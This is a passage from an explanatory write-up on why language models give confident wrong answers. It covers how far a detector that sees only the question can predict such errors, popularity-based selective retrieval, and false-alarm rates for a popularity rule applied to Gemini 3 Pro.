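The evidence that learned misconceptions increase confident errors is stronger than the evidence for how large the increase is. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention a question's subject together with the right answer, but measuring the effect of misconceptions would also require counting documents that support the wrong answer.

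### What the question alone can reveal

The causes differ in how much a detector could learn from the input. The table assumes a detector that measures how unusual or unfamiliar a question is. A probe trained on a particular model's errors could do better, because it learns which questions that model gets wrong.

| Cause of the error | Kind of input | Could an input-side detector catch it? |
|---|---|---|
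| Prompt unlike the fine-tuning data | OOD | Often, though the output may be obvious nonsense anyway |
| Fact rare or missing in the training text | Unfamiliar but ID | Partly, from the popularity of the subject |
| Question that reverses a stored fact | ID, with a familiar fact in a less familiar direction | Rarely |
| Half-familiar name | ID, with a familiar name and a missing fact | Rarely |
| Fine-tuning on unknown facts | Familiar, when it damages known answers | No |
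| Different introduction to a known question | Familiar | Rarely, since ordinary introductions also cause errors |
| Repeated falsehood or stronger rival association | Familiar | No |

An input-side detector is most likely to help with questions about rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* describes a system that looks up a Wikipedia passage only when the question's subject is unpopular. This improved results by up to 10% and halved the cost of running GPT-3. Retrieving a passage for every question was worse for large models, because the passage could cause errors on questions about popular subjects that they would otherwise have answered correctly.

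Popularity is still a weak guide to individual answers. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, its correlation with accuracy was about 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model and 0.1 for one of the smallest models. The answers to some obscure questions are also easy to guess, such as a person's nationality from their name. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject alone no longer tracked accuracy. A detector given only the question can't count how often the subject appears with the right answer, because it doesn't have the answer.

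For Gemini 3 Pro, a recent model, a rule that flags every fact from the least viewed fifth of pages would raise many false alarms. In a sample of 100 such facts and 100 from the most viewed fifth, the rule would catch 40 of the 56 failures when the model answers immediately, but it would also flag 60 facts the model gets right. When the model reasons first, the rule would catch 21 of 26 failures, and 79 of its 100 flags would be false alarms.
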